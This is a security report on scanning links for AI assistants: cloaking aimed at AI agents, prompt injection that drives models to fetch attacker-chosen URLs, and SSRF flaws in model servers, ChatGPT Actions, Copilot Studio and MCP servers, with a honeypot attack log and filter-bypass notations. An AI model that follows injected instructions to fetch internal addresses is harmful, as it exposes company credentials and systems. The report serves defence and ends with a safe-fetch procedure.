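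An injection classifier will correctly find nothing suspicious in a page that only reads "Loading". The gateway should record such a page as unscanned, and it can recognise one without another language model. Zhang combined simple signs, such as very little text or a redirect to the homepage, and identified 86% of the unusable responses in a reviewed sample, with a false-positive rate near 5%.

Rendering every page in a browser would close much of the gap, but it took a median of 19.7 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds for a simple download. The plugin version of NeuralTrust's analyser allows five seconds per page by default. Rendering also returned no usable content for 6.5% of the pages where the simple download had worked, sometimes because the site blocked the browser.

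Some attackers use scripts to hide instructions from scans. Unit 42 found an advertisement for military glasses whose page contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. One script stored the instruction encoded, decoded it after the page had loaded and inserted it off the screen. The script delayed this step until a quick scan would have finished. Another part of the script drew the text as a picture. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such a page got past a real AI reviewer.

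Once the scanner has the text, the error rates from the previous section apply, including false alarms on harmless texts about security. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) reports that most simple matches for injection phrases came from research papers, blog posts and security articles about injection. Google therefore used phrases as a first filter and then had a language model classify the candidates. In the search of 1.2 billion URLs, reviewers confirmed 43% of the matches.

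### Servers that show the scanner a different page

Cloaking means serving different content to different visitors. Phishing sites have long used it to show a harmless page to security companies and a fake login form to everyone else. *PhishParrot* (Nakano, Koide and Chiba, 2025) cites an analysis of 2,933 phishing kits, the ready-made packages criminals use to set up such sites. Cloaking was built into 96.5% of the kits, which mostly checked the visitor's network address and the user-agent header, a line in which a browser or program identifies itself. Cloaking can also happen inside the page. *From Past to Present* (2025), a survey of malicious-URL detection, describes pages that wait for the visitor to dismiss a pop-up or solve a verification code, which often stops an automated scanner.

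An attacker can also show the harmless page to people and the malicious one to AI agents. For *A Whole New World*, Zychlinski (2025) built a small programming documentation site. When its server recognised an agent, it returned a page requesting authentication with a secret key stored on the user's machine. The coding tool Cursor sent the key with each of the three models tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The demonstration was small and didn't report failure rates, and all three models have since had successors.

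Cloaking doesn't need an injected instruction. SPLX's *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) describes five invented job candidates, each with a résumé on a separate web page. For one of them, the server sent AI visitors a version with grander titles and more leadership experience. OpenAI's Atlas browser gave that candidate 88 points out of 100 and ranked her first. When the researchers gave the same model the versions that people see, she got 26 points and came last, while the other four scores stayed the same. The inflated résumé contains no instruction for an injection classifier to detect. The supplier could likewise show AI visitors a lower price or a shorter delivery time.

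The SPLX server recognised AI visitors by their user-agent alone. An agent can easily give a false one, but other traits are harder to disguise. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents, human visitors and ordinary crawlers on a website built for the study. It recorded their request timing, encrypted connection setup, request headers, and mouse and keyboard activity. A simple classifier using all four told every type apart with 100% accuracy. After only three requests, its F1 score was a little above 0.6, so a server that has to choose a page immediately would make more mistakes.

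A security scanner can try to look like the intended victim. The system built by Nakano and colleagues examines a suspicious site, finds similar past cases and has a language model choose a matching browser profile, country and type of network. Over 21 days and 32,487 URLs, it improved phishing detection by up to 33.8% compared with a standard scanner. It averaged 16.7 seconds per URL, so it suits a service that builds blocklists better than a gateway with a user waiting.

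A disguise may not be enough, because a gateway that scans before the model call always visits the link first. The server can send a clean page to the first visitor to a link and the malicious page to the next, without identifying either of them. Nobody knows how common cloaking against AI agents is. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* acknowledges that its data would not include cloaked pages, because it came from an ordinary crawler.

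### Giving the model the copy that passed

If the gateway scans one download of a page and the model reads another, the model may receive content the gateway never scanned. The two copies can differ because the site uses cloaking, has changed between downloads or loads a random advertisement, or because only one of the fetchers runs scripts.

As with an uploaded file, the gateway should give the model the text that passed the scan. It downloads the page once and puts the scanned text into the request in place of the link. Any further reading has to go through the same process, so the assistant should have no other tool that can open the address. A server then can't evade the scan by sending a clean page first and a malicious one later, because the model sees only what the classifier has examined. The classifier may still be wrong, and an inflated résumé would still pass.

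NeuralTrust states that, under a blocking policy, malicious content from a link never reaches the prompt because its analyser fetches and scans the page before the model is called. That follows only if nothing fetches the page again after the scan, and the documentation doesn't describe how the application could receive the scanned copy.

The gateway should pass on only finished text or a finished image. If it passes on HTML with working scripts, those scripts can load unscanned content when another browser renders the page. Plain text, however, loses the signs that a passage was hidden. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* ran 5,200 tests in which 13 models summarised pages with injections. The models followed 3.9% of the injections in plain text and 1.1% of those in a structured snapshot of the rendered page. A gateway that converts pages to plain text should therefore remove hidden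 elements first.

A fixed copy also won't work for an agent that has to log in, fill in a form and compare several results, because the agent needs a live page. The gateway can instead scan each result from the browsing tool before the model reads it.

### Who fetches the page

Whether the gateway can scan the delivered copy depends on which component does the fetching.

| Fetcher | What the gateway can inspect | What it can miss |
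|---|---|---|
| Application's server | The page's text, once the application has added it to the request | Anything the application does with the page beforehand |
| Gateway | The page itself | Nothing, if the model receives the same copy |
| Tool or MCP server | The tool's result, if the agent sends it to the model through the gateway | Further requests that the tool makes by itself |
| Model provider | The link in the request and the finished answer | The page |

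One application may contain several of these. AI SDK advises developers to secure each download where it happens, because a safeguard on requests to the model provider doesn't cover the toolkit's own file downloads, remote MCP servers or custom tools. Developers can replace the toolkit's download function, which is a convenient place to scan files and keep the scanned copies.

The gateway has the least control when the provider fetches the page, and one fetch can involve many requests. PPC Land's *AI agents caught masquerading as humans to bypass website defenses* reports that a researcher at the security company DataDome asked xAI's Grok to fetch one page and recorded 16 requests from 12 network addresses. None identified itself as Grok, and several imitated ordinary browsers. A server could have sent different versions of the page in response to different requests.

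The provider may not contact the site at all. For *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) set up 20 websites that gave each visitor different details, such as a different home town for the same invented person. They then asked 22 chatbots about the sites and traced the details in the answers to the visitors that had received them. Eighteen chatbots repeated such details, and ten of those repeated details given to a search engine's crawler.

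Seiden and colleagues next took half of the sites offline and told all bots to stay away from the other half. Twelve of the 18 chatbots kept repeating content from both groups. A gateway that scanned the live address would have found an error page or the current version, while the chatbot answered from a stored copy. If the supplier's page contained an injection last month but is clean today, the gateway can approve the link and the model can still read the old text.

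A company that wants every page scanned therefore has to turn off the provider's web access, or at least refuse links in fields such as file_url, and supply the content itself. It then loses the provider's search index and has to run its own fetching service. An assistant that can't reach private data or take actions may reasonably go without the scan, as it may during a scanner outage.

### What an inspection can set off

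Under web standards, an ordinary GET request should not change anything on the server, but opening many links does. Some unsubscribe a reader, confirm an appointment or approve an expense as soon as a program opens them. Others, such as certain password resets, sign-in links and private file downloads, work only once. If the gateway opens one of these to inspect it, the link no longer works for the user.

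If a gateway fetches a one-time download and passes on the copy, the model still gets the file even though the scan used up the link. This doesn't help when the scan uses up a sign-in link that the user needed. A gateway can reduce the harm by fetching a page only when the assistant needs to read it, rather than every time a URL appears in a pasted email. It can also ask the user before fetching links that look like sign-ins or confirmations. It should then keep the assistant's tools from opening those links too, since they could otherwise open them unchecked.

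Some URLs are secret, such as document-sharing links, which often contain a long random code that lets anyone who has it open the document. *Client-Side Zero-Shot LLM Inference for Comprehensive In-Browser URL Analysis* (2025) notes that sending such URLs to an outside analysis service may be unacceptable, and proposes analyzing them in the user's browser. A gateway that consults an outside reputation service can often send only the hostname, but then the service can't warn about a single malicious page on an otherwise safe site. The gateway's logs also need protection, because they may store the full URL for months.

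Inspecting links also exposes the gateway to server-side request forgery. When neither domain list is set, NeuralTrust's analyser fetches every URL it finds, so anyone who can get a link into a chat message or a tool argument can choose an address for the gateway's server to contact. The analyser therefore needs the same restrictions as any other fetcher of untrusted URLs.

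## How fetching a link exposes private systems

When the gateway opens the supplier's link, it sends the request from inside the company's network, where the supplier has no access. In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker chooses the URL to direct such a request to a system they can't reach themselves. The request is made with the gateway's network access and sometimes its credentials.

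Suppose the supplier's server answers the gateway with a redirect to an internal address:

1. The gateway connects to that address as it would to any other.
2. The service there checks where the request came from, if it checks anything, and finds one of the company's own machines.
3. The service answers.
4. The gateway treats the answer as the supplier's page.

The firewall blocks connections that start outside the company, so it doesn't stop this one, which starts inside. The request succeeds without any program crashing or running foreign code, because the gateway never checked whether the person who supplied the URL should be able to reach that address.

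### What a forged request can reach

| Destination | Typical address | What may answer |
|---|---|---|
| The fetcher's own machine | 127.0.0.1 (loopback) | Databases, caches and control pages meant only for local programs |
| Other machines in the company | Private ranges such as 10.x.x.x | Internal websites, programming interfaces and file stores |
| The metadata service | 169.254.169.254 | The cloud machine's settings and temporary credentials |
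| Services that accept only certain callers | Possibly a public address | A cloud database open only to the company's own servers |

Developers often leave loopback and internal services without a password because they assume only trusted programs can connect. Other services, such as a database, may have a public address and rely on a list of permitted callers. If the fetcher is on that list, a rule against non-public addresses doesn't protect the database (last row of the table).

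The metadata service is usually the most valuable target. Cloud companies provide it so that a program can look up details of the machine it runs on and get credentials without anyone storing a password on the disk. One path returns settings such as the machine's name and network configuration, and another returns a temporary token for the identity the owner assigned to the machine. The simplest form of the service requires no password because normally only programs on that machine can reach it.

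Until the token expires, whoever holds it can generally call the cloud company's management interface and do anything the machine's identity permits. On a well-configured machine, that may be very little. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026), a report from a cloud security company, notes that servers running AI models typically have broad permissions because they need to load model files and training data from storage. Some of these servers can also take on roles in the owner's other cloud accounts.

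### Attacks with and without a readable response

The damage depends partly on whether the attacker can read the internal service's response. In the worst case, the fetcher passes the full response back to the attacker, who can then browse internal systems page by page.

In blind SSRF, the attacker sees only side effects of the request, such as timing and errors, and not the response itself. A closed port usually refuses a connection immediately, while a firewall that silently drops the request leaves the fetcher waiting until it times out. A database that doesn't use HTTP may send back a reply the fetcher can't interpret, which produces a different error. By trying one port after another, an attacker can work out which services are running.

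An attacker can find out whether a fetcher makes requests by giving it the address of an outside server and watching that server's log. Blind SSRF can also do direct harm, because some internal services carry out an action whenever a program requests a certain address. But it usually exposes much less than an attack that returns the response, and a severity rating should reflect that.

### What a language model adds

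In ordinary SSRF, the attacker has to send a URL to the vulnerable server. If a model has a tool that fetches pages, the attacker can instead put the URL in a document and wait for the model to read it. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-5276* (2025) describes this kind of attack on an MCP server that converts web pages to Markdown. Once the AI application reads the attacker's prompt, the model can call the server's conversion tools, which request the address the attacker chose and return the response.

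The tool cannot reliably recognise such a call, since it looks the same as one the user wanted. *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that MCP servers typically pass model-generated parameters straight to the underlying tool.

The model can also make the response more useful to the attacker. An image fetcher normally discards a page of text because it can't decode it as an image. A tool that fetches pages for a model accepts almost any text, which the model can then repeat or summarise. If the attacker is using the chatbot directly, that text or summary appears in the chat. An attacker who only wrote a document the model reads still needs another way to get the information out.

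Microsoft's MarkItDown MCP server, which converts documents to Markdown, accepted any address, including the metadata service's, and could also read local files. According to Petri's *Critical MCP Server Flaws Turn AI Assistants Into Gateways*, Microsoft said this posed no significant risk to customers because a user would have to misuse the feature deliberately. That is reasonable for a person running the tool on a laptop, who can already read the laptop's files and has no metadata service to attack. It is less convincing when a model operates the tool after reading a stranger's web page, which may contain instructions to misuse it.

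Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) found in *VIPER-MCP* that agents often rewrite suspicious arguments before passing them to a tool, which can stop an attack. In one test of a different type of flaw, the agent kept replacing a malicious value with an ordinary project number. A program that revised the prompt after each failure got the value through in the fourth round. An internal web address is a well-formed URL, so a model may be less likely to correct it.

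A cautious model can't prevent a harmful fetch if the server fetches the link before the model receives the request. This is common with images, which the server has to download before the model can process them.

### Ten requests to a decoy model server

LMDeploy, the model-serving program from Shanghai AI Laboratory, used to have this weakness. It fetched any address in the image_url field without checking where the hostname led or blocking private and link-local addresses.

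GitHub published the flaw, CVE-2026-33626, in its main list of security advisories on 21 April 2026. Sysdig's researchers then set up a honeypot, a decoy server that runs vulnerable software to attract attackers. The first attack arrived 12 hours and 31 minutes after the advisory. It consisted of ten requests in a little over eight minutes:

| Time on 22 April (UTC) | Request | Likely purpose |
|---|---|---|
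| 03:35 | An "image" at the metadata service's credentials path | Steal cloud credentials |
| 03:37 | An "image" on loopback port 6379 | Find Redis, a program that keeps data in memory |
| 03:41 | An "image" on an outside server that logs its visitors | Confirm that LMDeploy makes requests |
| 03:41 | Three ordinary requests, one for the list of functions | Learn what else the server offers |
| 03:42 | An administrative command that disconnects another model server | Test whether outsiders can disrupt the service |
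| 03:43 | "Images" on loopback ports 8080, 3306 and 80 | Find a control page, a MySQL database and a web server |

Six of the ten requests used server-side request forgery. A separate weakness was that the affected versions of LMDeploy did not require a login for the administrative command by default.

Because the target was a honeypot, the attacker breached no customer and stole no real credentials. The log also doesn't show how much an attacker could have read on a real server. According to Sysdig, LMDeploy fetched the address and returned the content to the model, but a list of credentials is not an image and might have failed to load. The attacker could learn from the errors that the Redis and MySQL ports were open. Even if the attacker could not read every response, the flaw allowed someone on the public internet to map services that only the server itself could reach.

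The attacker switched between two models during the session, which Sysdig interprets as a precaution in case one refused. A refusal would not have prevented the request, because LMDeploy loaded the image before the model answered.

The 12 hours and 31 minutes may overstate how quickly the attacker acted. LMDeploy's developers had posted the advisory in their own project three days before GitHub added it to the main list, so someone watching the project had about three and a half days. Either way, a company that installs updates once a month would have been too late. No public attack code existed, but the advisory identified the file, the parameter and the missing check. Sysdig argues that language models can now turn such a description into a working attack, though it gives no evidence that this attacker used one.

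LMDeploy version 0.12.3 added a check that blocks every internal address the attacker tried. The check evidently left a gap, because the software later needed a fix for CVE-2026-63764, the redirect flaw described earlier.

Attackers also look for this type of flaw on real systems. ThaiCERT's *SSRF Vulnerability in Open-Source ChatGPT Developed by Chinese Developer Exploited in Attacks* (2025) cites figures from the security company Veriti about a third-party ChatGPT program unconnected to OpenAI's own service. Veriti recorded 10,479 attempts to exploit it in one week, all from a single network address, but the figure doesn't show how many succeeded. Veriti also reported that 35% of the affected organisations lacked adequate protection because they had misconfigured their firewalls or intrusion prevention systems.

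### A redirect and a header in two hosted services

Large AI companies have made the same mistake in their own services. In November 2025, the security engineer Jacob Krut disclosed a flaw in ChatGPT's custom GPTs, versions of the chatbot that users set up for a particular purpose. In a feature called Actions, the creator of a custom GPT enters the URL of an outside service, and OpenAI's servers send requests to it.

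Krut entered the address of the metadata service of Azure, Microsoft's cloud, on which this part of ChatGPT ran. As eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Exploited Through SSRF Flaw in Custom GPT Actions* explains, two safeguards stopped the first attempts:

- Actions accepted only HTTPS addresses, and the metadata service uses unencrypted HTTP. Krut supplied an HTTPS address on an outside server, which replied with a redirect to the metadata service. OpenAI's server followed it.
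- Azure's metadata service rejects any request that lacks a header called Metadata with the value "true". Actions let creators define a header for an API key and choose its name, so Krut used that field to add the required header.

The service then returned a valid token for Azure's management interface. Each safeguard depended on an assumption about the rest of the system. The HTTPS rule worked only if the server stayed at the address it had checked. Azure's header requirement works only if an attacker who controls a URL can't also control the headers, which is true of most simple fetchers but not of a feature for connecting to arbitrary services.

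According to SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Vulnerability Exposed Underlying Cloud Infrastructure*, the token could have given Krut access to the cloud infrastructure behind ChatGPT. The extent of that access would have depended on the permissions OpenAI had given the token's identity. OpenAI rated the flaw as high severity and fixed it quickly.

Researchers at the security company Tenable had already used the same technique, a redirect and a header, in 2024 against Copilot Studio, Microsoft's service for building custom assistants. Tenable's *SSRFing the Web with the Help of Copilot Studio* reports that requests to the metadata service failed when they used its address directly, wrote the address as a single decimal number, or used a hostname that resolved to it. Copilot Studio therefore had a fairly thorough check on destinations, but the check did not apply to the address in a redirect.

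Azure also refuses metadata requests that carry an X-Forwarded-For header, which intermediary servers add. Copilot Studio added this header automatically, but the researchers got around the restriction through a field that accepted line breaks inside a header's value. The assistant then displayed the machine's metadata as a chat message.

The metadata itself was not very sensitive, but Tenable's researchers obtained an access token by the same route. They used it to find an internal Cosmos DB database and get its master keys. The database accepted connections only from Microsoft's own network addresses, so an outsider could not have used the keys alone. Copilot Studio's requests came from one of those addresses, so the researchers gained read and write access by sending the keys through the assistant.

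The researchers saw no other customer's information immediately, but several customers shared the infrastructure. Microsoft rated the flaw, CVE-2024-38206, as critical.

### Fetches that developers overlook

Several recent flaws were in code that doesn't resemble a browser. A developer reviewing an application for this danger may overlook such code, because they will probably start with tools that have "fetch" or "browse" in their names.

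LangChain, a popular toolkit for building AI applications, has a function that estimates how many tokens a conversation will use. An image's token count depends on its dimensions, so the function downloaded the image to measure it. Fluid Attacks' *Server-side request forgery (SSRF) In langchain-core* explains that it did this for any address in the image_url field. Applications may count tokens when they write logs or check a budget, so the fetch could happen even if they never sent the message to a model. A company that blocked suspicious images just before the model call might already have fetched them.

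The advisory rates this flaw as low severity. The attacker can't see the response, a reply that isn't an image fails to load, and the request ends after five seconds. LangChain's fix checks the destination and lets developers turn off image downloads during counting.

In Pydantic AI, another toolkit, the dangerous URLs came from message history. If the user's browser stores the conversation and resends it, the user can edit earlier messages before the server receives them, and the server may treat them as its own records. According to Fluid Attacks' *Server-side request forgery (SSRF) In pydantic-ai-slim*, someone could add a file attachment that pointed to an internal address, and the server would download the file from there. Applications that used only URLs chosen by their developers were not affected.

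Whether Pydantic AI downloaded a file also depended on the model provider. It downloaded images, documents and most videos for Amazon's Bedrock service. For OpenAI's chat models it downloaded audio and documents, and for Anthropic it downloaded only plain-text documents. When the toolkit doesn't download a file, it can pass the link to the provider instead. A developer who switched providers could therefore introduce a new server-side fetch without changing the chat interface, and a test with the old provider would not have revealed it.

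mcp-atlassian, an MCP server that connects agents to the workplace programs Jira and Confluence, took the URL from the headers of the incoming request. Pluto Security's *MCPwnfluence* traces the flaw to middleware, code that handles each request before any tool runs, so a review of the tools and their parameters would have missed it. The server had been downloaded more than four million times. An attacker on the same local network needed no login and, by combining this flaw with a second one that allowed them to write files, could run code on the machine with two requests.

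Logging in can also trigger a fetch. When an MCP client (the program on the agent's side) connects to a server that requires a login, the server can reply with the address of a document describing how to log in, and the client fetches that document. Belt's *MCP SSRF via OAuth PRM Discovery* describes how a malicious server can give any address, including one inside the client's network. According to the overview page of Belt's series, *MCP Security Research*, the official MCP toolkits for Python and TypeScript made the request without checking whether the address belonged to the server, and this affected Claude Desktop and Claude Code. The attack is blind, meaning that the attacker does not see the response. The forged request is made by the user's own program, whereas in most server-side request forgery it is made by a server.

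To find every fetch, an operator can run the application in a test environment and put the address of a private logging server in each field that could hold a link, including old messages and request headers. Any visit in the log reveals a fetch, even one the developers never intended.

### How common the flaw is in MCP servers

MCP servers need particular attention because many are built to fetch content. *Otto Support*, part of a series on agent flaws by the security consultancy Bishop Fox, lists content retrieval among their most common functions. Estimates of how many are vulnerable differ enormously, largely because researchers count different things.

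The highest figure comes from the security company BlueRock, which examined more than 7,000 MCP servers. CloudSEK, another security company, reports the result as 36.7% "vulnerable to SSRF". Petri describes the finding as "unbounded network fetch behavior", meaning a server will request any address it receives. An attack requires this behavior, but whether it would achieve anything depends on where the server runs and who can influence it. A fetching tool on a student's laptop would count as exposed just like one on a cloud machine with broad permissions.

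The heading on MarkItDown in Bishop Fox's post includes the figure "2,500 MCP servers." This seems to be the same estimate, since 36.7% of 7,000 is 2,569, rather than a count of copies of Microsoft's flaw.

Sun and colleagues' system, VIPER-MCP, uses a much stricter test. It first analyses a server's code to see whether a tool's parameter can reach a dangerous function without passing an adequate check. For SSRF, the dangerous functions are those that make web requests. It then identifies which tool contains the problem and has a language model write prompts to make an agent call that tool with a malicious value. The agent runs against a live copy of the server, where added monitoring code records whether the value reaches the dangerous function. If the attempt fails, VIPER-MCP revises either the prompt or the value and tries again. It counts a flaw only if the attack has an observable effect.

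Sun and colleagues collected 39,884 public MCP server repositories written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. VIPER-MCP confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws of three types: SSRF, path traversal and command injection, in which an attacker's text runs as a command on the server. Of the 66 entries in their list of flaws with CVE numbers, 34 involve command injection and nine involve SSRF, one of which also involves path traversal.

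The total is about one flaw per 376 repositories, but this isn't a reliable estimate of the true rate. The test only works on servers that can start in isolation, which excludes many that depend on outside services. Sun and colleagues also exclude tools that do something dangerous by design, which might remove some general-purpose fetchers, although the list does include a tool for downloading URLs.

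VIPER-MCP's published miss rate also somewhat understates how often it misses flaws. It missed 10 of 130 servers with known flaws, or 7.7%, but it had discovered the flaws in 67 of those servers. If it found all 67 again, it missed 10 of the other 63, or 16%.

Three other reviews used different samples. For *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser of TrendAI had AI agents search about 19,000 repositories, then checked a sample of the alerts by hand. CyberneticsPlus (2026), which makes a scanner for MCP servers, tested a selection of servers that its staff could install without a paid account. Akamai's *One Is a Fluke, 3 Is a Pattern* examined how official MCP servers communicate with the databases and services behind them.

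| Study | Sample | What counted | SSRF findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueRock, reported by CloudSEK | More than 7,000 servers | Fetching without restrictions | 36.7% of servers |
| Sun and colleagues | 39,884 repositories | An attack that worked in a test | 9 of 66 listed CVEs |
| Oliveira and Fiser | 2,287 AI-generated alerts | Confirmation by a person | Not among the three most common types |
| CyberneticsPlus | 100 selected servers | Confirmation by the scanner's maker | 7 of 15 flaws |
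| Akamai | About 300 official servers | Weak security towards the back end | None of the three flaws it describes |

The TrendAI study shows how misleading an unchecked count can be. The first AI agent reported 17,558 vulnerabilities, and a second pass still left more than 15,000. From a sample of 2,287 of these alerts, a stricter agent kept 438, and the researchers confirmed 93, about 4% of the sample. They applied that 4% to the number of repositories to estimate roughly 770 vulnerabilities, but applying it to the 15,000 alerts they had sampled from would give about 610. Neither figure is specific to SSRF. News headlines that combine flaws of every type call for the same caution. For example, *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools* (Divya, 2026) reports 253 flaws of all types across 118 MCP servers.

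Unrestricted fetching seems to be common in MCP servers, but confirmed, exploitable SSRF is much rarer and usually not the most frequent serious flaw. No study in the table measures the share of servers in actual use that both accept URLs from untrusted text and can reach something valuable, which is the figure an operator would most like to know.

### Whether the problem is structural

The researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin argued in May 2026 that SSRF in MCP servers is a structural problem. If so, he predicted, teams with no code or owner in common would all produce it. By October, as Stanciuc reports, five organisations had fixed flaws that he had found:

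- Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases did not check the addresses it contacted or restrict redirects. A crafted path could send its requests to internal systems. The flaw, CVE-2026-14540, has a severity score of 8.0 out of 10.
- JPMorgan's server for searching documentation had two tools that fetched content. One compared the domain with an allowlist, but the other fetched any URL.
- DINUM, the French government's digital directorate, had a server for the national open-data platform that fetched URLs from others without adequate checks.
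- The database company Weaviate had to restrict a setting to Google's own hosts, and the Indonesian city of Tangerang fixed a flaw of the same type.

Mohiuddin says that five MCP servers of the US federal government still have open findings, including one for veterans' benefit claims.

The prediction came true, but this is weak evidence that MCP makes SSRF more likely. Mohiuddin was looking for this flaw, and five confirmed reports don't give a rate without the number of servers he examined and found sound. SSRF is also an old and common mistake in web software, so unrelated teams would still produce it if developers just forgot the check now and then. Testing whether MCP adds to the problem would require comparing MCP servers with other programs that fetch URLs.

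JPMorgan's case can support either view. One of the team's tools followed the rule, so the team evidently knew it, and the other tool's failure to follow it looks like an oversight. But JPMorgan had adapted the server from an Amazon project that never fetched a caller's URL. The danger appeared when someone added a fetching feature, and neither the protocol nor the surrounding code included a check by default.

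Mohiuddin partly blames the protocol. His draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), states that the MCP specification contains no binding security requirements. That goes too far, because the specification sets out an authorisation procedure, which Wang, Liu and colleagues mention. Akamai makes the narrower point that the protocol deliberately leaves developers to decide how a server communicates with the systems behind it. The authorisation procedure doesn't prevent SSRF, because an authorised caller can still submit an internal URL.

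Flaws outside MCP suggest a broader cause. Barnes (2026) reports in *Laravel AI SDK and Laravel MCP Security Fixes* that an AI toolkit for PHP fetched unchecked file URLs in its adapters for the Vercel AI SDK and AG-UI, two systems for connecting a chat interface to a server. Pydantic AI, written in Python, had the same flaw in its adapters for both systems. The projects use different languages, so one is unlikely to have copied the other's code. Both systems let the browser describe an attachment by its URL, and both projects' adapters downloaded the file without checking who had supplied the URL.

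LMDeploy, ChatGPT's Actions and Copilot Studio also have this problem, even without MCP. Each accepts a URL as ordinary input and passes it to a general web client. These clients normally connect to any address they can reach, and many follow redirects unless a developer disables this. A new fetching feature is therefore vulnerable until someone adds protection.

Developers who know about SSRF can still release faulty checks for it. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026), published on 2 December, describes a flaw in an MCP server that only fetches pages. The flaw was in the two functions that validate the URL and the resolved address. The entry gives it a severity score of 9.2 and lists no known exploitation. The server comes from the same GitHub account as the Markdown converter in CVE-2025-5276, so whoever released it had dealt with SSRF before.

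The evidence supports a modest version of Mohiuddin's claim. Each of the five organisations could repair its own server without changing the protocol, so MCP doesn't make SSRF inevitable. But the mistakes are related, because AI applications keep adding features that pass untrusted URLs to clients with permissive defaults. Fixing servers one at a time leaves the next feature exposed. A company can reduce that risk by having all its applications fetch URLs through one carefully tested function, and by limiting which systems each server can reach in case a developer bypasses that function.

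## Rules for fetching an untrusted URL

If all of a company's applications fetch URLs through one function, that function has to refuse internal destinations however an attacker writes or disguises them. The procedure below does this and applies a single time limit to the whole fetch, including redirects.

```
fetch(text, credentials):
    url = parse(text)
    drop credentials unless url is on the site they belong to
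    repeat up to 5 times:
        refuse unless the scheme is http or https
        refuse if url contains a username or password
        refuse unless the port is 80 or 443
        ips = every IPv4 and IPv6 address of the host
        refuse if ips is empty or any of them is non-public
        reply = request url, connecting only to an address in ips,
                with automatic redirects switched off
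        if reply is not a redirect:
            refuse if the content type is not an expected one
            return the body, or refuse if it exceeds the size limit
        next = parse(reply.location, relative to url)
        refuse if url is https and next is http
        drop credentials if scheme, host or port has changed
        url = next
    refuse
```

Most of these lines correspond to a flaw that someone has found in a real fetcher.

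### Scheme, username and port

The scheme is the part of a URL before the first colon. Some clients accept `file:` URLs, which point to files on the server's own disk. One is vLLM, a widely used program for running models on a company's own servers. It limited `file:` URLs to a folder the operator had chosen, but Corgea's *vLLM is vulnerable to Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF) through MediaConnector class* points out that this limit did not restrict requests over the network.

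Some fetchers accept only HTTPS, including the one in FastMCP, a toolkit for building MCP servers. This helps because an HTTPS client checks the server's certificate, and an internal service will rarely have a valid one for the attacker's hostname. However, these fetchers can't open sites that still use plain HTTP.

A username in a URL can make the destination look like a different site, as in the earlier example `https://supplier.example@other.example/`. Public web pages hardly ever need a username, so refusing URLs that contain one blocks few legitimate pages.

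The port rule mainly protects services, such as cloud databases, that have public addresses but accept connections only from the company's own servers. It also stops outsiders from using the fetcher to scan other people's machines. A supplier whose website runs on an unusual port would need an exception.

### Addresses to refuse

In the table, the number after the slash is how many leading bits of the address are fixed. An IPv4 address has 32 bits, so 10.0.0.0/8 covers every address that starts with 10, and 172.16.0.0/12 runs from 172.16.0.0 to 172.31.255.255.

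| Range | Use |
|---|---|
| 0.0.0.0/8 | "This network"; 0.0.0.0 often reaches the machine itself |
| 192.168.0.0/16, 10.0.0.0/8 and 172.16.0.0/12 | Networks inside homes and companies (private addresses) |
| 100.64.0.0/10 | Addresses shared inside a provider's network; includes Alibaba Cloud's metadata service |
| 127.0.0.0/8 | Loopback |
| 169.254.0.0/16 | Link-local; includes most metadata services |
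| 192.0.0.0/24, 198.18.0.0/15 | Protocol assignments and network testing |
| 224.0.0.0/4, 240.0.0.0/4 | Multicast (one sender, many receivers) and reserved |
| ::, ::1 | IPv6 unspecified and loopback |
| fc00::/7, fe80::/10, ff00::/8 | IPv6 private, link-local and multicast |
| ::ffff:0:0/96, 64:ff9b::/96 | IPv6 addresses that contain an IPv4 address, which the fetcher should extract and check |

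Published lists are often shorter. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* leaves out 0.0.0.0/8 and the shared range. OSV is a public database of flaws in open-source software. Its entry on LMDeploy's first flaw, *PYSEC-2026-2607*, recommended a check against five IPv4 ranges, which does not cover IPv6.

Accepting only addresses known to be public, as FastMCP does, is safer than blocking a list of reserved ranges. A range that the developer forgot, or that a standards body reserves later, stays blocked until someone permits it.

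### One address in several notations

An IPv4 address is a single 32-bit number, and the familiar dotted form just writes its four bytes separately. The metadata service's address can therefore also be written as an ordinary decimal number:

169 × 256³ + 254 × 256² + 169 × 256 + 254 = 2852039166

| Notation | 169.254.169.254 in that notation |
|---|---|
| Decimal | 2852039166 |
| Hexadecimal | 0xA9FEA9FE |
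| Octal bytes | 0251.0376.0251.0376 |
| IPv4 inside IPv6 | ::ffff:a9fe:a9fe |

Many clients accept several of these forms, and some also expand 127.1 to 127.0.0.1. A filter that searches the URL for the text "169.254.169.254" misses all four. Include Security's *Mitigating SSRF in 2023* (2023) adds that some public hostnames resolve to 127.0.0.1, so an attacker doesn't need an unusual notation. The fetcher should convert the host to a number and compare that number with the ranges.

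Custom code for checking addresses often fails. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-49857* (2026) describes a guard in auth-fetch-mcp, an MCP server that fetches pages requiring a login. The guard blocked 127.0.0.1 and ::1. To catch IPv4 addresses inside IPv6 ones, it also removed the prefix `::ffff:` and tested whether the rest was an IPv4 address. But SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-49857* explains that the URL parser in Node.js, which runs the server's JavaScript, had already rewritten `::ffff:127.0.0.1` as `::ffff:7f00:1`. The guard didn't recognize the remaining `7f00:1` as an IPv4 address, so it let the URL through.

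Another server, mcp-fetch, failed because its guard didn't remove the square brackets that URLs put around IPv6 addresses, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-80347* (2026). The guard didn't recognise `[::1]` as an address, so it tried to look it up as a hostname. The lookup returned no addresses, so the guard found no private ones and reported the URL as safe. The client then removed the brackets and connected to the server's own machine. This is why the procedure above refuses a URL if the lookup returns no addresses.

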